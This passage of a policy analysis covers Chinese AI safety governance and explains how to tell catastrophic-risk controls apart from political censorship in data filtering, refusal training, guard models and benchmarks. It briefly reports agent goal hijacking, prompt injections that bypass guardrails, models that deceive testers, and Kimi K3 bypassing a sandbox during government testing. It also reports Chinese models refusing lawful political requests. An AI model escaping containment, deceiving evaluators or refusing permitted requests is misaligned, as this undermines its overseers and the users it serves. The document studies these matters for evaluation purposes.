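The longest appendix, about nine pages in the Chinese text, is a risk management framework for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by using tools and software. The main text sorts their risks into four kinds. An agent may misuse an identity or permission, such as a stolen login. It may misunderstand its goal or let an attacker redirect it. It may call a tool that someone has tampered with. It may store false or stolen information in its memory. Much of this is ordinary computer security, but goal hijacking and excessive permissions could also lead people to lose control of a capable system.

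Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, explained the emphasis in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the text of a state television interview. Wen said that since late 2025 large models had moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks, so their online actions can now have physical consequences.

The CAC issued joint guidelines on AI agents in May 2026. They call on developers to get better at detecting, intervening in, blocking and recovering from improper agent behaviour. They also name "operational loss of control" as a security risk and reserve the final decision for the user. Geopolitechs found that the guidelines devote a surprising amount of space to decision boundaries, traceability and human oversight. It attributed this to concern about what agents could do to society once they can act on their own, and not simply to fear of AI becoming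 "too smart".

### Where forbidden content fits

Illegal content also appears among the inherent risks in 3.0, as a possible result of other faults. An attacker may hide instructions in the input that make a model bypass its guardrails and produce "illegal information". False or biased training data may weaken a model's "value alignment" and have the same result. The same class of risks includes an entry on models that deceive their testers.

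TC260 uses "alignment" and "guardrails" both for work that keeps a powerful model from pursuing harmful goals and for work that keeps a chatbot from producing forbidden text. An English-speaking researcher who sees these words in a Chinese company's safety report will probably think of the first meaning. The report counts as evidence of catastrophic-risk practice only if the company also states which behaviours it tested for.

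### What binds and what only advises

The Future of Life Institute found in mid-2026 that China had no binding national rule addressing frontier risk. Officials have published and announced a good deal since then, but by early November none of it had clearly created such a rule.

| Document or plan | Content on catastrophic risk | Status |
|---|---|---|
| National standard on generative AI | None by name | Recommended, but binding in practice through filing |
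| Frameworks 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0 | Loss of control in all three; weapons knowledge in 2.0; cyberattacks and deceptive models in 3.0 | Guidance |
| Guidelines on agents, May 2026 | Detecting and stopping improper agent behaviour | Policy guidelines |
| Industry ministry's benchmark, July 2026 | None by name; includes tests of attempts to bypass safeguards | In preparation |
| AI legislation and life-cycle safety standards | Reportedly aimed at loss of human control, among other things | Announced without a text or date |

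Although Framework 3.0 isn't compulsory, Wen described it as a yardstick that officials can use when they supervise a firm. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would. They point out that TC260 drafted a plan for the necessary standards four months after Framework 1.0, and that some of those standards were in force by October 2025. The ones they mention concern labels on AI-generated content. They give no example of a binding standard on weapons or loss of control, so a rater can infer little from this speed about when rules on those subjects will arrive.

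Chinese officials have described gaps in testing. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's Data and Technology Support Centre, said that China urgently needed regular professional tests of training data for contamination, of open-source components for backdoors, and of how well guardrails work. In the same report, Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system that combines companies' own assessments with outside verification and spot checks by regulators. Wang's remark suggests that much of this system does not yet cover the risks in Framework 3.0. In January, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, had written that defences for AI were still at an exploratory stage and that companies urgently needed a systematic framework.

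As of July 13, 2026, a research centre under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology was recruiting companies and experts to build a safety benchmark, a standard set of tests for comparing models (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). The benchmark will cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness, with 31 risks in five categories. The national standard also has 31 risks in five categories, which suggests that the centre is starting from the same list. If so, the benchmark will mostly measure content security and other ordinary harms.

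The new benchmark could help with catastrophic risk indirectly. The national standard requires only simple questions and answers, while the benchmark is to include automated attacks and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. A developer that learns to make its model resist jailbreaks about pornography may also get better at making it resist jailbreaks about explosives. But the benchmark would not show whether a model knows how to make a weapon, or how it behaves when it has tools and a long task.

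Broader legislation is further away. In August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the senior Foreign Ministry official for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up research into such legislation. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a summary of reports by Bloomberg and others, says the government's economic planning agency announced in early November that it was preparing laws on data, computing power, algorithms and key uses of AI, and planning safety standards for the whole life of a system. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba are among the companies likely to fall under the rules. The reports give no text, timetable or method of checking compliance, so a rater scoring a company in late 2026 can't hold it to these rules.

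### What companies have promised

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed commitments from the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a state-backed trade body. They promised dedicated safety teams, adversarial testing before release, protection of data and infrastructure, more openness about what their models can do, and research on frontier safety. A rater can check some of these promises from outside, for example by looking for a published account of a model's limits. The commitments set no dangerous-capability threshold that would oblige a company to hold back a model.

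Z.ai had made a stricter commitment at the Seoul summit seven months earlier. Companies that signed there agreed to publish a safety framework, with thresholds for severe risks, by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Z.ai had still not published one when the Future of Life Institute collected evidence for its summer 2026 index.

The most detailed Chinese equivalent of a Western frontier framework came from outside the large commercial developers. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. It sets red lines, which are outcomes that no developer should accept, and yellow lines, which are early warnings. A model below the yellow line can go into ordinary use with monitoring. A model between the two lines needs stronger safeguards and a controlled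 release. If a model crosses the red line, the developer should suspend development or deployment.

The laboratory also used the method to test leading Chinese and American models for manipulation of people, deception, self-replication, uncontrolled AI research, and help with cyberattacks and with biological and chemical weapons. It found no model past a red line, but could not rule out that most had passed the yellow line on biological and chemical risks. The tests show that researchers in China have the skills and the legal room to test for dangerous capabilities and publish the results, so a commercial developer that publishes nothing can't easily blame Chinese regulation. A rater should still credit the work to the laboratory, because the framework adds no safeguards at a company that did not adopt it.

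### What four developers publish

None of the three Chinese companies in the summer 2026 AI Safety Index, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, had published a safety framework. The reviewers told all three that relying entirely on government guidance amounted to "complete passivity" toward highly advanced AI. Their criticism has more force because the binding rules require companies to test their models' answers repeatedly for subversion and discrimination but don't require them to test for weapons uplift.

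The reviewers found Z.ai more open than Alibaba and DeepSeek. It had also built some safety research into its products and had some arrangements for responding to incidents and for limiting threats from models it uses internally. Alibaba disclosed more than its peers about how often its models show misaligned behaviour, and it divides safety work between the team that builds its Qwen models and a company-wide security team. The reviewers listed no comparable progress for DeepSeek.

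DeepSeek published a safety evaluation with its 2025 *Nature* paper on the R1 model. The company rated the model by itself as moderately safe, roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and safer when an added risk-control system screened the conversation. Most of the tests concerned harmful requests and jailbreaks. They are evidence about controls on ordinary harms, but they don't measure how much the model could add to an attacker's abilities.

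Moonshot is not in the index. It removed cyberattack data from Kimi K3.1 Pro and published a comparison of the model's hacking ability before and after, which is the clearest example among the four of a catastrophic-risk control with a measured effect. In August 2026 an earlier model, Kimi K3, bypassed a sandbox, or isolated test environment, at Britain's AI Security Institute. The test gives raters evidence about the model that Moonshot's own announcements might not have included, and it shows that the institute can test open Chinese models.

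Safety work done before release is especially important when a company publishes its model's weights. Hall (2026), in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, explains that the makers of closed models can restrict users and update safeguards as new dangers appear, while anyone who downloads open weights can modify the model and remove its safeguards. Framework 3.0 makes the same point and adds that a developer cannot repair every copy at once. A rater assessing an open model should therefore look first at whether the developer tested for dangerous capabilities before launch and left dangerous knowledge out of training. Refusals on the company's own website are weaker evidence of what downloaders can do.

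Hanna Foerster, a computer science researcher at the University of Cambridge, told Hall that much of the danger lies in the software around a model, which can turn a chatbot into an agent that can access files and run code. A developer that publishes only weights may control little of that software. TC260's advice on permissions and tool calls mostly applies to whoever builds the agent.

### Counting published safety tests

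In October 2026 SemiAnalysis, a California technology research firm, published a count of how often Chinese developers disclose safety tests. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), citing Reuters, describes the method. The researchers reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and September 15, 2026 by Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. They looked for a published safety result that they could match to each specific model, and checked whether the result was available by launch. Two rows in the table were calculated by subtraction.

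| Finding | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Matched safety result, available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| Matched safety result, not available by launch | 22 | 2.6% |
| Some safety disclosure, but no matched result | 13 | 1.5% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |
| Total | 857 | 100% |

The low share at launch is the most useful figure for a rating. A result published later can inform users, but it can't show outsiders that the developer considered the risk before release. With open weights, people may already have downloaded and altered the model by then.

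The overall percentage is harder to interpret. An average of 95 releases per company suggests that the total includes many sizes and variants of the same model. If a developer releases a model in six sizes, each in two versions, and publishes one thorough report on the largest, a count by release could record one disclosure out of twelve. The period also begins in 2021, before the current content rules and most international commitments on frontier safety. A rater judging a company's present conduct would do better to check its latest flagship models, as the AI Safety Index does in its Risk Assessment domain. The count also covers only Chinese companies, so it doesn't show how they compare with American ones.

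A published safety result also does not have to concern catastrophic risk. It can be a score for refusing abusive requests. The 31 matched releases are therefore an upper limit on how many have a published, matched test for weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, and the true number may be much smaller.

The count doesn't cover tests that companies ran in private, as the report on it acknowledges. Every developer that files a public chatbot has to run the standard's content tests, and the results go to the regulator, not to the public. Some of the 813 releases without any disclosure almost certainly went through this process.

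Private tests for catastrophic risk are harder to infer, because no binding rule requires them. A company might run them out of caution, or because it expects new rules, and keep the results from competitors. It might also run none. Outsiders can't tell which is true of a company that publishes nothing, so a rater who gives it no credit is scoring openness as well as safety practice.

A company can correct that impression without publishing a full report by answering the Future of Life Institute's survey. The survey has six questions about outside safety testing before release and nine about safety practices, frameworks and teams. Of the three Chinese companies in the index, only Z.ai responded.

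## Telling the purpose of a control when the mechanism is shared

A developer can train a classifier to block instructions for making a nerve agent, then retrain it on different examples to block criticism of the Communist Party. Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *Position*, a conference paper on censorship and AI alignment, that every common method of shaping a language model's behaviour can serve either purpose. The methods push a model toward whatever behaviour its developer chooses, whether or not the choice is good.

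A rater therefore can't classify a control by its technique. More useful evidence is the list of topics the control targets, who wrote the test items, the threshold at which someone has to act, and the results for each topic.

### Filtering training data

A language model learns most of what it knows from a large collection of text, and a developer can remove unwanted material before training on it. Simple filters drop pages that contain listed words or come from listed websites. More advanced filters use a classifier to judge what a page is about, so they can also remove pages that express a particular viewpoint. Ball and Hackemann rate filtering training data as the most expensive and deepest form of control. A model can't state a fact that its training data never contained unless someone supplies it later, in further training or in the prompt.

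The content rules require Chinese developers to filter out forbidden political material, and developers can also add approved text. Ball and Hackemann note that the Party newspaper People's Daily has produced a "mainstream values corpus" for training Chinese models.

For catastrophic risk, the main Chinese case is Moonshot's removal of hacking material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), a summary of the company's announcement, the model kept getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws as Moonshot did more post-training, in which a developer trains an existing model further on examples and practice tasks. Moonshot had not set out to teach hacking. It traced the improvement to security-related text in its general training data and security exercises among the practice tasks, and removed both.

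Moonshot measured the effect using recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing, with the software's defences switched on. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives Moonshot's scores for two other models on the same test.

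| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, version trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. According to AsiaOne, Moonshot's stated aim is that its downloadable models should not push hacking ability beyond the "absolute frontier". The released model fits that aim because it scored below DeepSeek's. But the aim would also allow Moonshot to release a more dangerous model whenever a competitor had already done so.

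This control almost certainly belongs in the catastrophic-risk class, because it targets software exploitation, the test measures what the model can do, and the comparison isolates the effect of the filter. The filter also seems to have been narrow, since the released model scored 65.7% on a general test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. Moonshot's motives are less clear. The week before the announcement, China had proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware, so the company may have been thinking of regulators as well as attackers. The control would be in the same class either way, because the class depends on what the control protects.

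A rater will rarely find a before-and-after comparison for a political filter. Gaps in a model's knowledge are weak evidence of one, because someone other than the developer may have censored the text the model was trained on. Ball and Hackemann cite research in which Western models gave censored answers when prompted in Simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China. They attribute this to state influence on the Chinese text available for training.

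It is easier to rule filtering out. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, asked GLM-Z1, an open model from Zhipu, 32 politically sensitive questions. In English, the model answered all of them accurately and in detail, including provocative questions about Tiananmen. In Chinese, it refused questions about Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong. The model could still give the facts after whatever filtering Zhipu did, so something else must have caused the refusals.

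### Training a model to refuse

After the first stage of training, developers teach a model how to behave using example questions with good answers, some of which are refusals. They can also ask people to compare pairs of answers, train a second model to predict their preferences, and reward the main model for answers that the second model scores highly. Some developers use written guidelines instead of human comparisons. Whoever selects the people or writes the guidelines decides what the model will refuse, whether a request to culture a dangerous pathogen or a question about the 1989 protests.

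Researchers have found two ways to separate political refusals from other refusals. One is to compare models from different countries. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, distinguish "global" censorship, which all major models share, from "local" censorship, which appears in one model but not in the others. They used 1,965 articles that censors had deleted from the Chinese internet to draw up a list of 96 sensitive topics. They then gathered questions on those topics from Twitter, Reddit and a language model, and discarded any that one or more of three American models flagged as unsafe. Of the remaining questions, they kept the ones that DeepSeek's R1 censored, about 10,030 in all.

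The researchers kept only the questions that R1 censored, so that figure is not a refusal rate, but it does show the form the censorship takes. R1 gave a stock positive statement about China in 97.3% of cases and openly refused in the other 2.7%. In both kinds of response, it skipped the written reasoning it normally produces before answering.

Comparing models can also mislead, because it can show that a refusal is unusual but not that it is political. If one cautious company trained its model to refuse detailed virology questions that its competitors answered, those refusals would count as "local" too, so a rater still has to read the questions to tell whether a refusal is political.

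The other way is to keep the request the same and change only the country. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used 216 requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity. A third were set in Chinese cities, a third in cities of a foreign democracy and a third in invented places. The wording was otherwise identical. The paper tested four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) and four American ones (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash). The table gives the share of English requests that each group refused.

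| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

General caution can't explain a gap of 62 percentage points in refusal rates between requests that were identical except for the country. Kimi, for instance, gave a detailed plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city, but when the city was Chinese, it refused and pointed the user to official channels. The American models also refused more often when the request concerned China, though their gap was a little over a third as large.

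Liu and colleagues also found that the Chinese models were more likely to refuse requests about organising than requests for criticism. They refused 59.7% of requests that involved bringing people together and 32.6% of those that only expressed an opinion. Even when the activity supported the government, they refused 53.7% of requests about organising and 23.6% of those for opinions. This matches earlier research on Chinese social media, where censors were most likely to remove posts that could lead to collective action. A rater who looked only for refusals to criticise the Party would miss much of the political control. The models still refused 42% of the critical requests that involved no organising.

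Average refusal rates were much less informative. When Liu and colleagues compared political requests with other harmful requests of similar severity, the Chinese models' extra tendency to refuse the political ones was 18.4 percentage points. This difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.243), and it fell to about zero when they excluded GPT-4o and Gemini.

Political control also takes forms other than refusal. When Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment in Chinese, 23% of the political answers avoided the request without refusing it, compared with 2% in English. Frank found a similar shift over time in Alibaba's small open models. He asked each model 16 sensitive questions in Chinese, and an AI judge scored the answers from 1 (neutral) to 5 (pure Party talking points).

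| Model | Released | Questions refused | Average score of the other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 of 16 | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 of 16 | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |

Counting only refusals would make the newest of the three models look the least censored. The scores are rough because they come from sixteen questions and one AI judge, but human reviewers found the same kind of slant. They read 32 Chinese answers from each of four models and found Party framing in 94% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers, 78% of those from a small version of DeepSeek-R1, and none of those from Zhipu's GLM-4-9B, 88% of which were accurate. These models differ even though all three companies work under the same content rules, so a rater needs results for the particular model and can't infer its level of political control from the company's nationality.

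### Classifiers that screen inputs and outputs

A developer can also leave the main model unchanged and add a smaller classifier, often called a guard model, that reads the user's question or the answer and blocks anything it classifies as unsafe. Ball and Hackemann describe such controls as cheap, quick to change and shallow, since the main model's knowledge and behavior stay the same. They cite Financial Times journalists who saw the Chinese model Yi-large write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal.

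Alibaba publishes a guard model that anyone can download. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes versions that classify a complete text and versions that check an answer while the main model is still generating it. The guard covers 119 languages and dialects and sorts unsafe content into nine categories.

| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Violent | Instructions for violence, including making or acquiring weapons; depictions of violence |
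| Non-violent illegal acts | Advice on hacking, stealing or making drugs |
| Sexual content | Sexual imagery and descriptions |
| Personal information | Unauthorised disclosure of names, addresses, medical records and similar data |
| Suicide and self-harm | Encouragement or methods |
| Unethical acts | Discrimination, hate speech, harassment, defamation, extremism |
| Politically sensitive topics | Deliberate falsehoods about government actions, historical events or public figures |
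| Copyright violation | Unauthorised copying of protected works |
| Jailbreak (questions only) | Attempts to override the model's instructions |

The political category covers only information that is demonstrably untrue and risks deceiving the public or harming society, so an accurate account of the 1989 protests would not qualify. But the guard learned the category from labelled examples, so its behaviour depends on where the labels came from. The Qwen Team used more than 1.19 million examples, some with human labels. Several Qwen models voted on labels for the unlabelled ones, and the team checked this method against a small set that people had labelled. Frank found heavy Party framing in smaller Qwen models, so a rater has reason to check what the guard treats as a falsehood about Chinese history.

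Other guards list political content more explicitly. *SingGuard* (2026) divides it into five kinds: rumours, advocacy of overthrowing a political system, incitement of unrest (including illegal protests), distorted accounts of sensitive historical events, and attacks on political figures (including malicious caricature). A rater could place most of this list in the political class without running a test, though it also contains personal threats against officials, which most countries prohibit.

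The threshold matters as much as the list. Qwen3Guard labels each text safe, controversial or unsafe, and the installer chooses whether to treat controversial texts as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) point out in *TWGuard* that the middle label leaves the decision to the installer. A question about same-sex marriage, for example, might deserve different labels in Singapore and Taiwan. Working at a Taiwanese telecom company, they built a guard from real Taiwanese prompts and found that regional political terms were among the main causes of error in existing guards.

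Classifiers can reduce catastrophic risk by blocking weapons instructions, but Qwen3Guard's categories make that effect hard to measure. Weapons fall under "violent" with all other violence, and hacking is listed beside theft. A high score for blocking violent content could come entirely from questions about knives. To count the guard as a catastrophic-risk measure, a rater would need separate results for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and for serious cyberattacks.

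Publishing a guard also doesn't prove that the publisher uses it. Alibaba could run a different filter in its own app. The Qwen Team did demonstrate using the guard's judgments to train a language model, so the filter's categories can also shape how a model itself behaves.

### Test question banks

A question bank tests a model but doesn't block anything itself. A developer uses the results to decide whether to retrain the model, add a filter or release it.

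Ball and Hackemann cite a 2024 report that the CAC required developers to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus another 5,000 to 10,000 that the model must decline. About half of the second set concerned political ideology and criticism of the Party. The later national standard requires far fewer questions of both kinds, and at most about a third of the refusal questions it assigns to particular risks are political. Developers' actual question banks may therefore be more political than the standard suggests, although the report predates the standard's final text.

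Tests for catastrophic risk, such as Moonshot's dangerous-capability test, usually measure whether a model can do a dangerous task, while a refusal bank measures whether it will answer. A high score on a refusal bank therefore counts in the developer's favour, but a high score on a capability test is a warning. A rater can often tell the two kinds of test apart by their thresholds, even without seeing the questions. A pass mark for a regulator suggests content security, and a score that triggers safeguards suggests catastrophic-risk practice.

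Who wrote the test tasks also matters, because Moonshot chose its own hacking tasks and could have picked ones that suited its argument. Government institutes had already tested the previous model with their own tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), from the British and American government AI testing bodies, found Kimi K3 significantly below the newest leading models.

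A question bank's title may not show whether its questions test for safety or censorship. The China Media Project found academic research filed under terrorism in a set of Chinese test questions. Naseh and colleagues found the reverse in a public collection of 1,156 prompts on topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. Many of the prompts asked for something harmful in a Chinese political setting, so OpenAI's o3-mini-high declined about 83% of them. If a rater used this collection to measure censorship, a Chinese model that refused most of the prompts would look heavily censored, even though an American model also refused most of them.

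Small question sets give unreliable results. Frank first asked each of a range of models eight questions on sensitive Chinese topics and eight matching questions about Western events. Moonshot's Kimi K2 censored the Chinese topics 88 percentage points more often, but with 32 questions of each kind, the gap fell to 9 points. The gap for MiniMax, another Chinese developer, fell from 61 points to zero. Baidu's ERNIE censored the Western topics 50 points more often in the first test, but the Chinese topics 74 points more often in the larger one. With eight questions of each kind, one changed answer moves the gap by 12.5 points, so a rater shouldn't change a grade because of a few screenshots.

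### Weights, later training or the hosted service

A political refusal can come from the model's weights or from software the provider runs around the model. Naseh and colleagues found that R1's censorship persisted when they ran the downloaded model without DeepSeek's servers. They believed R1 was the first model to behave this way, since earlier reports were about online chatbots. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identified an internal feature in both DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 associated with Chinese government positions. The researchers used 30 neutral questions about subjects such as Taiwan and Falun Gong to measure how the feature affected the models' answers.

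A control in the weights could come from the original training text or from later training. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) compared the finished version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with a base version that had received only the first stage of training. The researchers trained the base model to reproduce the finished model's internal activity on harmless text, then looked for topics on which the two still differed. Politically sensitive questions about China stood out most. The same procedure on a pair of Meta's Llama-2 models showed no such difference. This suggests that the effect came from Alibaba's later training, though the comparison can't show that it was deliberate. The same topics also ranked in the top 5% of groups for unusual reactions in a DeepSeek base model, so some of the sensitivity there may have come from the original text.

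Political refusals and safety refusals also appear to be largely separate inside most models. Frank calculated which pattern of internal activity distinguishes political questions from ordinary ones and which distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, then measured their overlap on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The overlap was close to zero in models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Microsoft and the Chinese company 01.AI. In Zhipu's GLM-4 it reached 0.93 in the early layers with one set of political questions, but only 0.16 with a broader set. A developer can therefore probably train a model to refuse dangerous requests without also making it refuse political ones, which supports scoring the two separately.

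Hosted services add further controls. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes filters on DeepSeek's servers that monitor questions and answers in the official app and interrupt or overwrite responses about subjects such as Tiananmen or Taiwan. The form of a refusal is a clue to where it comes from. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) distinguishes error messages, prewritten messages and refusals the model composes itself. Errors and prewritten messages suggest a filter around the model. Composed refusals suggest that the control is in the model itself, although some occur only because the model doesn't recognise a name.

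These filters can affect questions that have nothing to do with politics. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) tested eight Chinese-provider models on questions about company reports. Of 23,736 attempts, 18 (0.08%) ended in a refusal, and the main trigger was the name of a Chinese political leader in the report. No model from outside China refused anything. Kimi K2.6, when reached through its native route, produced 20 refusals, six of them to questions about Nintendo's report, which contained nothing politically sensitive.

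Several studies can't separate the model's behaviour from the provider's. Liu and colleagues counted blocks by the provider's platform as refusals, so their 86.1% figure covers both the models and the services. Frank could score the downloaded Qwen3-8B, but several Qwen models accessed through an application programming interface (API) returned too many errors to use, possibly because of an extra filter. Anzen Research warns that some refusal figures in its audit of Kimi K3 measure the provider's behaviour as well as the model's.

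A rater should therefore state which product the tester used. The products differ as follows.

| Product tested | Controls that can affect the answer | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's app in China | Training, hidden instructions, classifiers on the servers | What Chinese users experience |
| The developer's API | Training and any filters the provider adds | The model and the provider together |
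| Downloaded weights | Training, plus anything the tester adds | What every downloader starts with |

If a company blocks weapons questions only in its app, a rater who tested the app and gave the company full credit would overrate its open model. By contrast, Moonshot's data removal is part of K3.1 Pro itself, so it carries over wherever the weights are used. Political controls in the weights carry over too, and *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that censorship in DeepSeek's weights can pass into other companies' products without their users knowing. A rating should also record the test language, since GLM-Z1 answered questions in English that it refused in Chinese.

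### Five questions for sorting a control

A rater can place a control in one of the three classes by asking these questions in order.

1. Where does the control act: in the weights, in the API or only in the app?
2. What does it block, who drew up the list, and at what threshold does it act? The answer should come from the actual items, because headings are unreliable.
3. Does the result change when the request stays the same and only the country or government changes? If it does, the control is political.
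4. If it doesn't, could the blocked material help someone cause mass harm, or does the control limit a model's ability to do so? If so, the control belongs in the catastrophic-risk class, provided that separate results show an effect on that danger.
5. Do most developers elsewhere block the same material? If so, and the control has not already been classed, it is an ordinary-harm control. Anything left over needs a closer look before the rater scores it.

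When parts of a control give different answers, the rater should split it and class each part.

Suppose a Chinese company reports that it screens every answer in its app with Qwen3Guard in strict mode, and asks for credit under catastrophic risk. Under the first question, any credit applies only to the app. If the company also publishes its model's weights, people who download them don't get the filter.

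To answer the second question, the rater can look at the nine categories, the labels partly assigned by Qwen models, and the setting that blocks controversial texts as well as unsafe ones. The third question requires a test, such as preparing pairs of accurate statements, one about the Chinese government and one about a foreign government, and seeing which ones the guard blocks. If it blocks mainly the Chinese ones, the political category is a political control, whatever its written definition. If it blocks only falsehoods, and does so equally for every country, the category is closer to an ordinary-harm control against disinformation.

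On the fourth question, the guard covers weapons and hacking, but the company has offered no results for biological weapons or serious cyberattacks, so the rater gives no catastrophic-risk credit yet. Under the fifth question, the rater classes sexual content, self-harm, personal information and copyright as ordinary harms, along with most of the violent, illegal and unethical material. The rater classes jailbreaks by what the user was trying to obtain. The company would receive credit for the ordinary-harm controls in its app, and the rater would score the political category separately after the paired test.

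## Reading safety benchmarks that include political content

A refusal benchmark is a list of requests that a model should decline, and the score is the share it declines. Whoever writes the list decides what counts as safe behaviour. If the list includes requests to criticise a government, a model trained to avoid such criticism earns a higher safety score. A rater who sees only the total can't tell that censorship produced part of it.

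The Future of Life Institute uses a benchmark of this kind, AIR-Bench 2024, as one of its nine indicators under Current Harms. *AIR-BENCH 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) draws its risk categories from eight government documents from the European Union, the United States and China, and from 16 policies of nine AI companies, including DeepSeek and Baidu. Most earlier benchmarks took theirs from academic papers or the researchers' own intuitions. The benchmark has 314 narrow risk categories, grouped under 45 broader ones, and 5,694 prompts. A model scores best by refusing all the prompts.

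### Which categories come from Chinese rules

The team explains the categories in *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024). The paper's five Chinese sources include the Interim Measures and TC260-003, the predecessor of the current national standard. Together, these sources mention 23 of the 45 broader categories, as many as the EU's rules do. Most of the 23 are harms that other governments also regulate, such as discrimination and invasion of privacy.

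One broader category, "Disrupting Social Order", appears only in the Chinese government's rules and in the company policies of DeepSeek and Baidu. It contains 12 narrow categories. Eight are opposing constitutional principles, subverting state power, undermining national unity, damaging the state's interests, damaging its honour, undermining religious policies, promoting cults and promoting "feudal superstitions". The other four are inciting unlawful assemblies, associations, processions and demonstrations.

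The average category has about 18 prompts, so these 12 should have roughly 218. The table uses the same average to compare them with other parts of the benchmark.

| Part of AIR-Bench | Narrow categories | Share of categories | Estimated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy and discrimination | 132 | 42.0% | 2,394 |
| Disrupting Social Order | 12 | 3.8% | 218 |
| Other political uses, such as campaign material and false voting information | 13 | 4.1% | 236 |
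| Cybersecurity | 12 | 3.8% | 218 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4 | 1.3% | 73 |
| Everything else | 141 | 44.9% | 2,557 |

AIR-Bench has about three times as many prompts on disrupting social order as on weapons of mass destruction. Privacy and discrimination take up a large share of the benchmark because the team paired each kind of violation with each kind of data or personal trait. For example, eight privacy violations and nine types of data make 72 categories. The team also left out companies' responsible scaling policies, which describe what developers will do if a model becomes dangerously capable. AIR-Bench mainly tests controls on ordinary harms, so a high score is weak evidence that a developer manages catastrophic risks well.

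A few political items fall outside the 12 political categories. The criminal category includes "undermining social stability", harm to government interests and harm to international relations. Counting these would bring the political total to 15 categories and about 272 prompts. Another narrow category combines denying well-documented atrocities with denying the deeds of martyrs. Many countries condemn the denial of atrocities, while Chinese content rules often protect martyrs' reputations.

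AIR-Bench raises a model's score for refusing any of these prompts, so it rewards refusing political speech wherever a prompt asks for something that a free country would allow. The team recognised this problem in the taxonomy paper, where it uses the word "censorship" for Chinese regulators' efforts to make companies avoid risks such as "subverting state power", and warns that covering more categories isn't necessarily good. DeepSeek's policies covered more categories than any other company's in the study, partly because it was the only one operating in all three jurisdictions, so a rater who counted prohibited uses would have ranked it first.

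Not every refusal in these categories is censorship. Requests for help planning a violent coup and for a leaflet about an unauthorised march could both fall under the same Chinese heading, but only the second is lawful political activity in most democracies. Zeng and colleagues have published all their prompts, so a rater can read and sort the roughly 200 in these categories.

### How much the political prompts change the scores

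The Future of Life Institute's grading sheet lists each model's average score and its score on each of the benchmark's four parts. The 12 Chinese categories are about 23% of the 52 categories in one part, Societal Risks. GPT-5.5 scored 0.97 on that part, which means it answered about 3% of the prompts there. It must therefore have refused at least 87% of the prompts in the Chinese categories, even if every prompt it answered came from them.

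The same reasoning gives the minimum number of prompts in the 12 categories that each model must have refused, and from that a range for its average without those categories. The lower end assumes that the model refused all of those prompts, and the higher end assumes that it refused only the minimum consistent with its Societal Risks score.

| Model | Published average | Societal Risks | Minimum refusals in the 12 categories | Average without them |
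|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 (Z.ai) | 0.94 | 0.97 | 87% | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0.93 | 0.97 | 87% | 0.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 0.86 | 0.94 | 74% | 0.85–0.86 |
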